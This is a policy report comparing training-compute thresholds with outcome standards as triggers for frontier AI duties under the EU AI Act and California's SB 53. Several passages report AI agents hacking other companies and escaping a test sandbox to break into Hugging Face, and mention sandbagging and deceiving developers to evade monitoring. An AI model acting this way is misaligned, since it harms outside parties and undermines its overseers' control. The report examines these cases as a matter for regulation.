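# Outcome Standards and Input Thresholds as Triggers for Frontier AI Obligations

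## Who a safety rule covers and what it requires

Frontier AI laws place safety obligations on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law needs a test to identify the few developers it covers. Most legislators have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26.

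Scholars and lawmakers dispute the use of training compute to decide which models a safety rule covers. The operations in a training run are easy to count, but their number is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Some critics would base obligations on measured results or actual harm instead. Others would require firms to write their own safety plans and follow them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition of frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Because this definition is relative, the models it covers change. Newer models have long since overtaken the paper's examples, which were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a "catastrophic risk" under the state's SB 53 includes a foreseeable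 and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. In this report, catastrophic harm means harm on roughly that scale or above.

### Trigger and duty

The trigger is the test that decides whether a firm or product falls under a legal duty, and the duty is what the law then requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, includes both when it describes the design problem as settling "which entities must comply with which obligations". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the problem into five decisions. A lawmaker has to decide which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric to use, and, for the duty, which requirements to impose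 above that value.

People easily confuse the two questions, and did so long before AI. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, summarised a workshop of American regulators and researchers and found several meanings of "performance-based" in use. In one, the law requires a level of performance, while in another, a firm's performance determines which tier of rules applies to it. Someone who calls for outcome-based AI regulation could likewise mean a law that requires every covered model to pass a safety test, or one that exempts every model that passes.

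### Three kinds of duty

A rule can require either that a car have lights or that its driver be able to see in the dark. An American court drew this distinction in a 1988 case against General Motors, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes the court in its work on regulation.

The rule about lights is a prescriptive rule, which names the equipment or steps a firm must use. The rule about seeing is an outcome standard, also called a performance standard, which sets a result and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based duty would make a bus company study the dangers of night driving on its own routes, write a plan to control them, follow the plan and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort the three by the stage of a firm's work that the regulator targets. Management-based duties apply at the planning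 stage, prescriptive rules at the acting stage and outcome standards at the output stage.

The borders between these types of rule are not sharp. The court noted that its two rules differ little in practice, since a driver who must see in the dark needs lights. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of a US National Academies study, Coglianese (2019) makes the general point that an outcome standard offers no more freedom than a prescriptive rule when only one method can achieve the required outcome. The study committee also found people calling management-based rules "performance-based," so the label alone is a poor guide to what a rule requires.

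Any trigger can go with any of these duties. The table pairs two kinds of trigger with all three duties. Four of the six entries are real rules, and two are invented.

| Trigger | Prescriptive duty | Outcome standard as duty | Management-based duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input passes a set amount | Over 10^26 training operations: notify the US government (Executive Order 14110, since rescinded) | Over 10^26 training operations: keep the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack below a limit (invented) | Over a set quantity of a listed chemical: analyse the hazards and write procedures to control them (US process safety rule) |
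| A result passes a set level | Over 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, at certain kinds of plant: obtain a permit (US Clean Air Act) | High score on a test of hacking skill: hold compliance with requests for attack code below a set rate (invented) | Over 45 million monthly users in the EU: assess systemic risks (Digital Services Act) |

A compute threshold and an outcome standard are alternatives only when both are proposed as the trigger. A legislature could use compute to decide which firms a rule covers and then require those firms to meet an outcome standard. California instead combined a trigger based on size with a management-based duty. According to the bill summary on the website of CalMatters, a news organisation, large frontier developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework.

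### What an outcome standard measures

"Outcome" covers at least four different things, and they behave differently as law.

The most literal outcome standard is based on actual harm, such as workplace deaths or injuries. Coglianese and Nash cite this as the extreme case of a performance standard. It matches the rule's purpose about as closely as possible, but the penalty comes only after the harm has occurred.

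A standard can instead be based on a measured release, such as the sulphur dioxide leaving a smokestack. A monitor in the stack measures the gas continuously, so the regulator can act before anyone falls ill.

Other safety rules require a product to pass a test. An electrical component, for example, must pass a test for shock resistance. In the United States, a laboratory must find no more than 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of a child's toy, a limit that Bommasani and colleagues cite. Such rules work only to the extent that the test reflects ordinary use.

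The last version uses a calculated probability. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Engineers have to calculate the aviation figure because a single aircraft would need to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. A regulator who must approve the calculation may end up dictating how firms do it. Coglianese and Nash warn that strict modelling requirements can bring back many of the drawbacks of prescriptive rules.

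Rules that specify an outcome also vary in precision. One example requires that vegetation beside a railway "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", while a more precise version requires the plants to be at least three feet from the track. An inspector has to use judgement to apply the first rule but can check the second with a tape measure.

### From inputs to harm

A trigger can be based on a model's inputs, its capabilities, the risk experts estimate from those capabilities, or actual harm. In this order, each trigger is closer to what the law is meant to prevent, but it also comes later and, until harm occurs, is harder to measure.

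A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, because it depends largely on the planned size of the model and its dataset. The companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Other inputs work less well as thresholds because outsiders may be unable to observe the size of a training dataset, and spending is hard to compare between developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 nonetheless used a training cost threshold of $100 million.

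The weakness of compute as a trigger is that it is related to harm only indirectly, through a series of imperfect correlations that Heim and Koessler trace. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, meaning its error on the data. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, but some abilities appear in jumps and a few tasks have got worse with scale. Greater capability in turn raises risk, depending on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Techniques applied after the main training run further weaken the relationship between compute and harm. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the gain from these techniques is equivalent to using up to 5 to 20 times the training compute.

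Capability is a better guide, since a terrorist cannot use a model to help design a pathogen if the model lacks that ability. But evaluators can only test a model during or after training. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score. A developer may also choose tests that make its model look safe, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

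Estimated risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. A large advantage is that a regulator could compare a cyber danger with a biological one in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Aviation and nuclear power have used such estimates for decades. AI has little accident history to calibrate them, so they rely on risk models and expert judgement. A firm that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

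Actual harm is the last trigger in the chain. It is a poor trigger for rare catastrophes, both because it comes late and because years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is still about 90%.

Timing also limits which triggers in the table can be paired with which duties. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied. A duty to protect a model from theft during training likewise needs a trigger that the developer can evaluate beforehand, and compute is the main candidate. Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute as a first filter, capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and risk estimates to help set the capability levels. This division seems right, though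 it relies heavily on capability tests.

### Estimating training compute

For the standard kind of language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

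Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10^25 operations and 36% of the Californian threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, it would reach the European threshold at about 4.2 trillion training tokens and the Californian one at about 42 trillion.

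Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the example training run would take 10,000 A100s 19 weeks. It would take longer in practice because real training runs fall short of the rated speed. In 2024 they estimated a cost of $7 million per 10^25 operations, which they call optimistic. At that price, renting newer chips for the run would cost about $25 million.

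Lawyers applying the formula must still decide which parameters and which training to count. In "sparse" models, only part of the network works on each token, so N should count only the active parameters. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use, usually added only about 1% more compute in the cases they knew of in 2024. The EU's law points towards a cumulative count. By mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues were listing newer complications, including large-scale synthetic data and a shift of compute from training to the moment when the model answers a question, where a training threshold does not count it.

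### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm by covering a harmless one. For a given metric, raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better metric.

A compute threshold set for general-purpose models can be far too high to cover specialised biological models, which need roughly a hundredth of the compute, according to Heim and Koessler. The American executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler doubt that even this works well, because compute is a less reliable guide to what such models can do and a low threshold covers a great many developers.

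A threshold based on staff numbers instead of computing operations would miss small firms that build powerful models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, and needlessly cover a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. A trigger can also fail if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that worked this way, and warn that such rules can end with hardly anyone complying.

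Legislators know that their thresholds will miss some risks. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

How much an error matters depends on the duty. A false alarm means some unnecessary paperwork for the developer if the law requires only a notification, but it can keep a product off the market if the law blocks a release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and treats them as a way to pre-select models for closer attention. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude metrics should trigger light, reversible duties, while more burdensome duties should wait for better evidence. This approach limits the harm from false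 alarms but does less about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since they get no scrutiny under that law however light the duty is. A light duty does allow a lower threshold, because it places little burden on the developers of harmless models caught by the rule.

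## The European Union's training-compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training compute is a crude metric, so to limit errors the Act lets developers argue for an exemption and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, apply the same duties to models below the threshold.

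### From general-purpose model to systemic risk

These duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because developers cannot easily check a model against that definition, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers or courts.

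Article 51 of the Act classifies some general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but kept this figure.

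The legal test is capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says that benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission had not yet added any benchmarks when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, so compute remained the main evidence of capability.

### Notification and rebuttal

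Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin when the developer makes it, perhaps months before there is a model to test. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the model's total compute for as long as the model is in use. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer calculated it.

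A developer can contest the classification in the same notification, but it must show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission suggests supporting the argument with benchmark scores, including forecast scores if training is not finished, and details of the model's design and data. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the challenge succeeds, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

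A developer cannot escape the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission considers the risk still present and in need of continued management. In the terms of the previous section, safeguards are part of the duty and do not affect whether it is triggered. The rebuttal therefore removes only one kind of false alarm, a model that used a great deal of compute but turned out mediocre.

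### Designation and changes to the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the amount of compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The recital also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons.

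This power to designate models could correct many of the errors of a compute threshold, but only if the Commission uses it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had de-prioritised further rules on the criteria for designation. Officials can still designate models under the existing annex, but developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have little guidance on what would lead to designation.

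The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Article 51 requires it to do so when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make a change necessary to reflect the state of the art. There is no formula or timetable for these changes.

### Counting the operations

The Act counts cumulative training compute, though Heim and Koessler prefer to count only the main training run. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance measures only the main run, and that firms may fine-tune the same model many times. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

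| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training existing models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a parent model for use in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

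Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger parent model.

Developers may estimate the total from the size of the model and its data, using the formula in the previous section, or from the chips:

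Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The guidelines put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion operations a second and assume 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25 and be over the threshold without knowing it. This error matters to a firm deciding whether it has to notify. It hardly matters for most other purposes, because 10^25 is a round number and danger does not change abruptly there.

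### Firms that modify another firm's model

Many firms adapt models they did not build. Under the guidelines, such a firm normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too.

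If the original developer has not disclosed its compute and the second firm cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, in the example, a firm that does not know the original figure becomes responsible after adding about a quarter as much compute as one that knows it.

The Commission chose a relative limit because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more operations than retraining a small one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used fixed limits instead. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), the bill would have covered modified versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

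### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that officials can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. They can also have a model recalled from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) notes that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Developers may follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

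The first big dispute under these powers has little to do with compute. In October 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin) described a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc) said that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the conduct at all, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

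The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Under the narrow reading, a developer could train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP, use it only for research and owe none of these duties, and changing the compute threshold would not prevent this.

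### Why data is harder to use

A legislature could set a threshold on the amount of training data instead of compute. In the EU's systemic-risk test, dataset size is only one factor officials weigh when they designate a model, and Annex XIII sets no figure for it. The Commission prefers compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number.

A threshold of 30 trillion training tokens would treat models alike even if their training compute differed greatly. The guidelines list several small models, including one with 600 million parameters and one with 1.7 billion, that developers trained on 36 trillion tokens each. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would use 8.6 × 10^25 operations, more than 600 times as many as the 600-million-parameter model.

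Data is also harder to count than compute. Another model on the list read a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times. A lawmaker would have to decide whether to count that as 61 billion tokens or 10 trillion, but a compute total already includes the operations used in every pass. Data quality is even harder to measure. A thousand pages of laboratory protocols might add more to a model's dangerous abilities than a million pages of celebrity news, and there is no agreed unit for that difference.

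The figure for a dataset would also be difficult to check, because a developer can copy, filter or delete the files without leaving much for an inspector to see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute is easier to govern because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and because governments can restrict access to the chips.

A compute threshold can still depend on the content of the training data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. Developers of models above the general threshold had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests.

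The lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which creates a problem separate from Heim and Koessler's doubts about it. A model might be trained with 5 × 10^24 operations on data that is one-tenth biological sequences. About 5 × 10^23 of those operations went to the sequences, five times the lower threshold. The order would not have covered the model, because most of its data is not biological sequences and its total is well below 10^26.

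### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, defend compute thresholds only as a way to find the models that regulators should examine more closely. Their case rests mainly on regulators having nothing better to measure so early, and less on compute being a good measure of danger.

A developer can count operations before training, without agreeing with the regulator about what makes a model dangerous. Outsiders can check the count against cloud companies' billing records. A high threshold also spares small firms, universities and individual researchers, who cannot afford such large training runs. But many start-ups can already afford the estimated $7 million for 10^25 operations, and Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing to bring smaller developers over any fixed threshold. Triggers based on company size would avoid that problem but create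 others.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a less capable model, which achieves part of the law's purpose. This argument holds as long as the training method stays the same, and most of the objections below concern developers who change it.

Pistillo and colleagues also want a way to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the Act mostly uses compute as they recommend, though it uses it as somewhat more than a filter. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP owes the full set of duties at once and must prove that it should be exempt. This is more defensible because the duties are mainly management-based, so how much a developer must do to reduce risk depends largely on what its own assessment finds.

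### Falling compute needs

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take:

After one year: 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

After two years: 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

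It would drop to the EU threshold after about 2.1 years. This would take 3.3 years if the annual fall were twofold and one year if it were tenfold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists training-compute figures for some well-known models. Two come from the developers, and the research group Epoch AI estimated those for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold |
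|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 |

These figures allow a rough check on the threefold assumption. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and used about a sixth of the compute. If the two models were equally capable, the compute needed to reach that capability fell nearly threefold a year. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two models and one of the two compute figures is an outside estimate.

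Heim and Koessler reply that the decline is gradual, which gives regulators time to adjust, but they are unsure whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. A higher threshold would save effort if experience shows that models just above the current one pose little risk, or if society learns to defend itself.

The growth of the largest training runs complicates this further. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that these runs were growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in around 20 months. The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. But as training runs grow, more developers pass 10^25, and many of their models are no longer among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend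 raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. By Epoch AI's estimate, a 10^26 threshold would have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025.

The real disagreement is therefore about what the threshold should track. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says it does not have a fixed level of ability in mind. On that definition, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because that ability is still dangerous after better models appear. Better defences could make it less dangerous, but they do not arrive on the same schedule as new models. The second aim seems more important for preventing catastrophic harm. If the threshold were raised, achieving that aim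 would depend more on the Commission's power to designate models below it.

### Computation at run time

Training thresholds also leave out the compute that a finished model uses to improve its answers, for instance by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. In a later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that uses much more compute for each answer. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

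Even so, Ansari would keep training thresholds as an early screen and add controls on the use of models. A screen can work without compute determining capability exactly, as long as dangerous models mostly lie above the threshold. Heavy use of run-time compute makes that less likely.

The EU's counting rules deal with a small part of the problem. They count the operations a model uses to reason at length when a developer is producing private training data, but not when a customer is using the finished model. Developers that already owe the duties must keep assessing their models' risks for as long as the models are in use, so they would have to consider what extra run-time compute makes possible. A developer whose model is below the threshold has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model.

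Regulators could monitor run-time compute through the companies that host the models. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari reviews for monitoring or controlling model use, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The mechanisms work best when the hosting company cooperates, and Ansari rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. They are also of limited use for models that people download and run on their own machines.

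### Distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation lets a developer transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one, and the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the large model from the small model's total. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the synthetic text takes about 8 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold. Including the large model's training would raise it to 3.8 × 10^25.

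There are good reasons not to count the parent model's training compute towards a distilled model's total. If it counted, the developer of a tiny model for summarising e-mails could owe the same duties as the developer of the large model it was distilled from. The parent is also likely to be the more capable of the two, and its developer already owes duties for it if it is on the EU market. The exclusion is harder to defend when a different firm trains the small model and leaves out the parent's safeguards. The Commission could designate that model, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

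Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because a little extra training can add much more capability than its share of compute would indicate. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share that Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14% of the main run's compute. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore falls far short of the one-third limit, and the Commission accepts that few firms may currently reach it. It reasons that the original developer should anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. This is plausible for common uses of a model, but less so when someone sets out to remove the safeguards of a model whose weights are public, because the original developer can foresee this but do little about it after release.

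### Distributed training and self-reported figures

Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. The operations still count toward the threshold wherever they take place, but a developer that fails to report them is harder to detect. Rahman recommends registering smaller groups of chips in response.

Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari writes that none of the EU, the United States or Britain had set up an independent technical way to check reported compute. The closest substitute is cloud companies' billing records, but a single company's records do not show what a customer runs elsewhere or in its own data centre. In one set of tests, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but no one has systematically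 tested it against developers who disguise their work.

The Commission's new powers partly make up for this. Officials can demand the records behind an estimate and fine a developer that refuses to provide them. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, officials can designate its model anyway, and the duties then apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. These powers work well against a known company with large sales in Europe, but much less well against a developer no one has heard of.

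## California's compute threshold and the Hugging Face attack

California sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and no official can extend the law to a model below it. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, but it defines most of these by death, injury or very large damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A state official said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

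### SB 1047 and the Governor's objection

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the Legislature passed in 2024. It would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers of covered models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

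SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by a poorly supervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them. According to thezvi's blog summary, *Guide to SB 1047*, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, follow it, and publish it with its test results.

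Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the cost threshold could easily have been harder to meet than the compute threshold. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $7 million per 10^25 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost $70 million, which is below the $100 million threshold. A developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, or about 2.9 × 10^26 if the price halved. The act's dollar amounts would also have risen each year with inflation. A state agency could have set new compute thresholds, but lowering them would not have affected models that cost less than $100 million to train.

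Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had written to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom objected in part to the bill's trigger. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes him as writing that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He worried that a smaller model might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year after the veto, he signed a law with the same compute threshold.

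### The two thresholds in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

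| Duty | Model below 10^26 | Model above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Model above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | No | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Basic facts and a summary of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes, normally every three months |
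| Report critical safety incidents | Encouraged | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |

Most of the demanding duties therefore depend on both thresholds, but incident reporting depends on compute alone. A start-up with no revenue must report a critical incident if its model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, while a company with $50 billion in revenue does not have to report the same incident if its model took 9 × 10^25.

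The bill was narrowed in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature would have to pass any change as a new law.

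California's compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications. The statute does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 on generating private training data, the EU total is 1.2 × 10^26. If California's count excludes the synthetic data, its total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model under the statute.

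The definitions also seem to leave a gap when one firm modifies another's model. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second firm adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that developer itself used, and neither firm used 10^26. In the EU, the original developer would owe duties for the first model because its compute is well above the threshold of 10^25.

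Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 does not require developers to tell officials when a model passes the threshold, and developers do not have to publish a model's compute when they release it. California officials may therefore not know which models their law covers.

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Both states place their main duties on large frontier developers, a category that California defines by both compute and revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million, the news site The Paypers reported in November 2026. Developers covered by the Act will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 as a law on large frontier developers.

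### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines an incident in terms of "catastrophic risk", which, like critical harm in SB 1047, is defined by the size and cause of the harm. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must also contribute to it in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The law excludes some risks, such as those from a model repeating information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere.

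A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

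Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. This is partly because the same round of late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the committee analysis. The loss-of-control clause requires a developer to report if its model escapes and injures one person, but does not cover a more sophisticated escape that injures no one.

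The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must give the Legislature and Governor an anonymised summary each year. So even if the law had applied to the Hugging Face attack, the public might have learned little from OpenAI's report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

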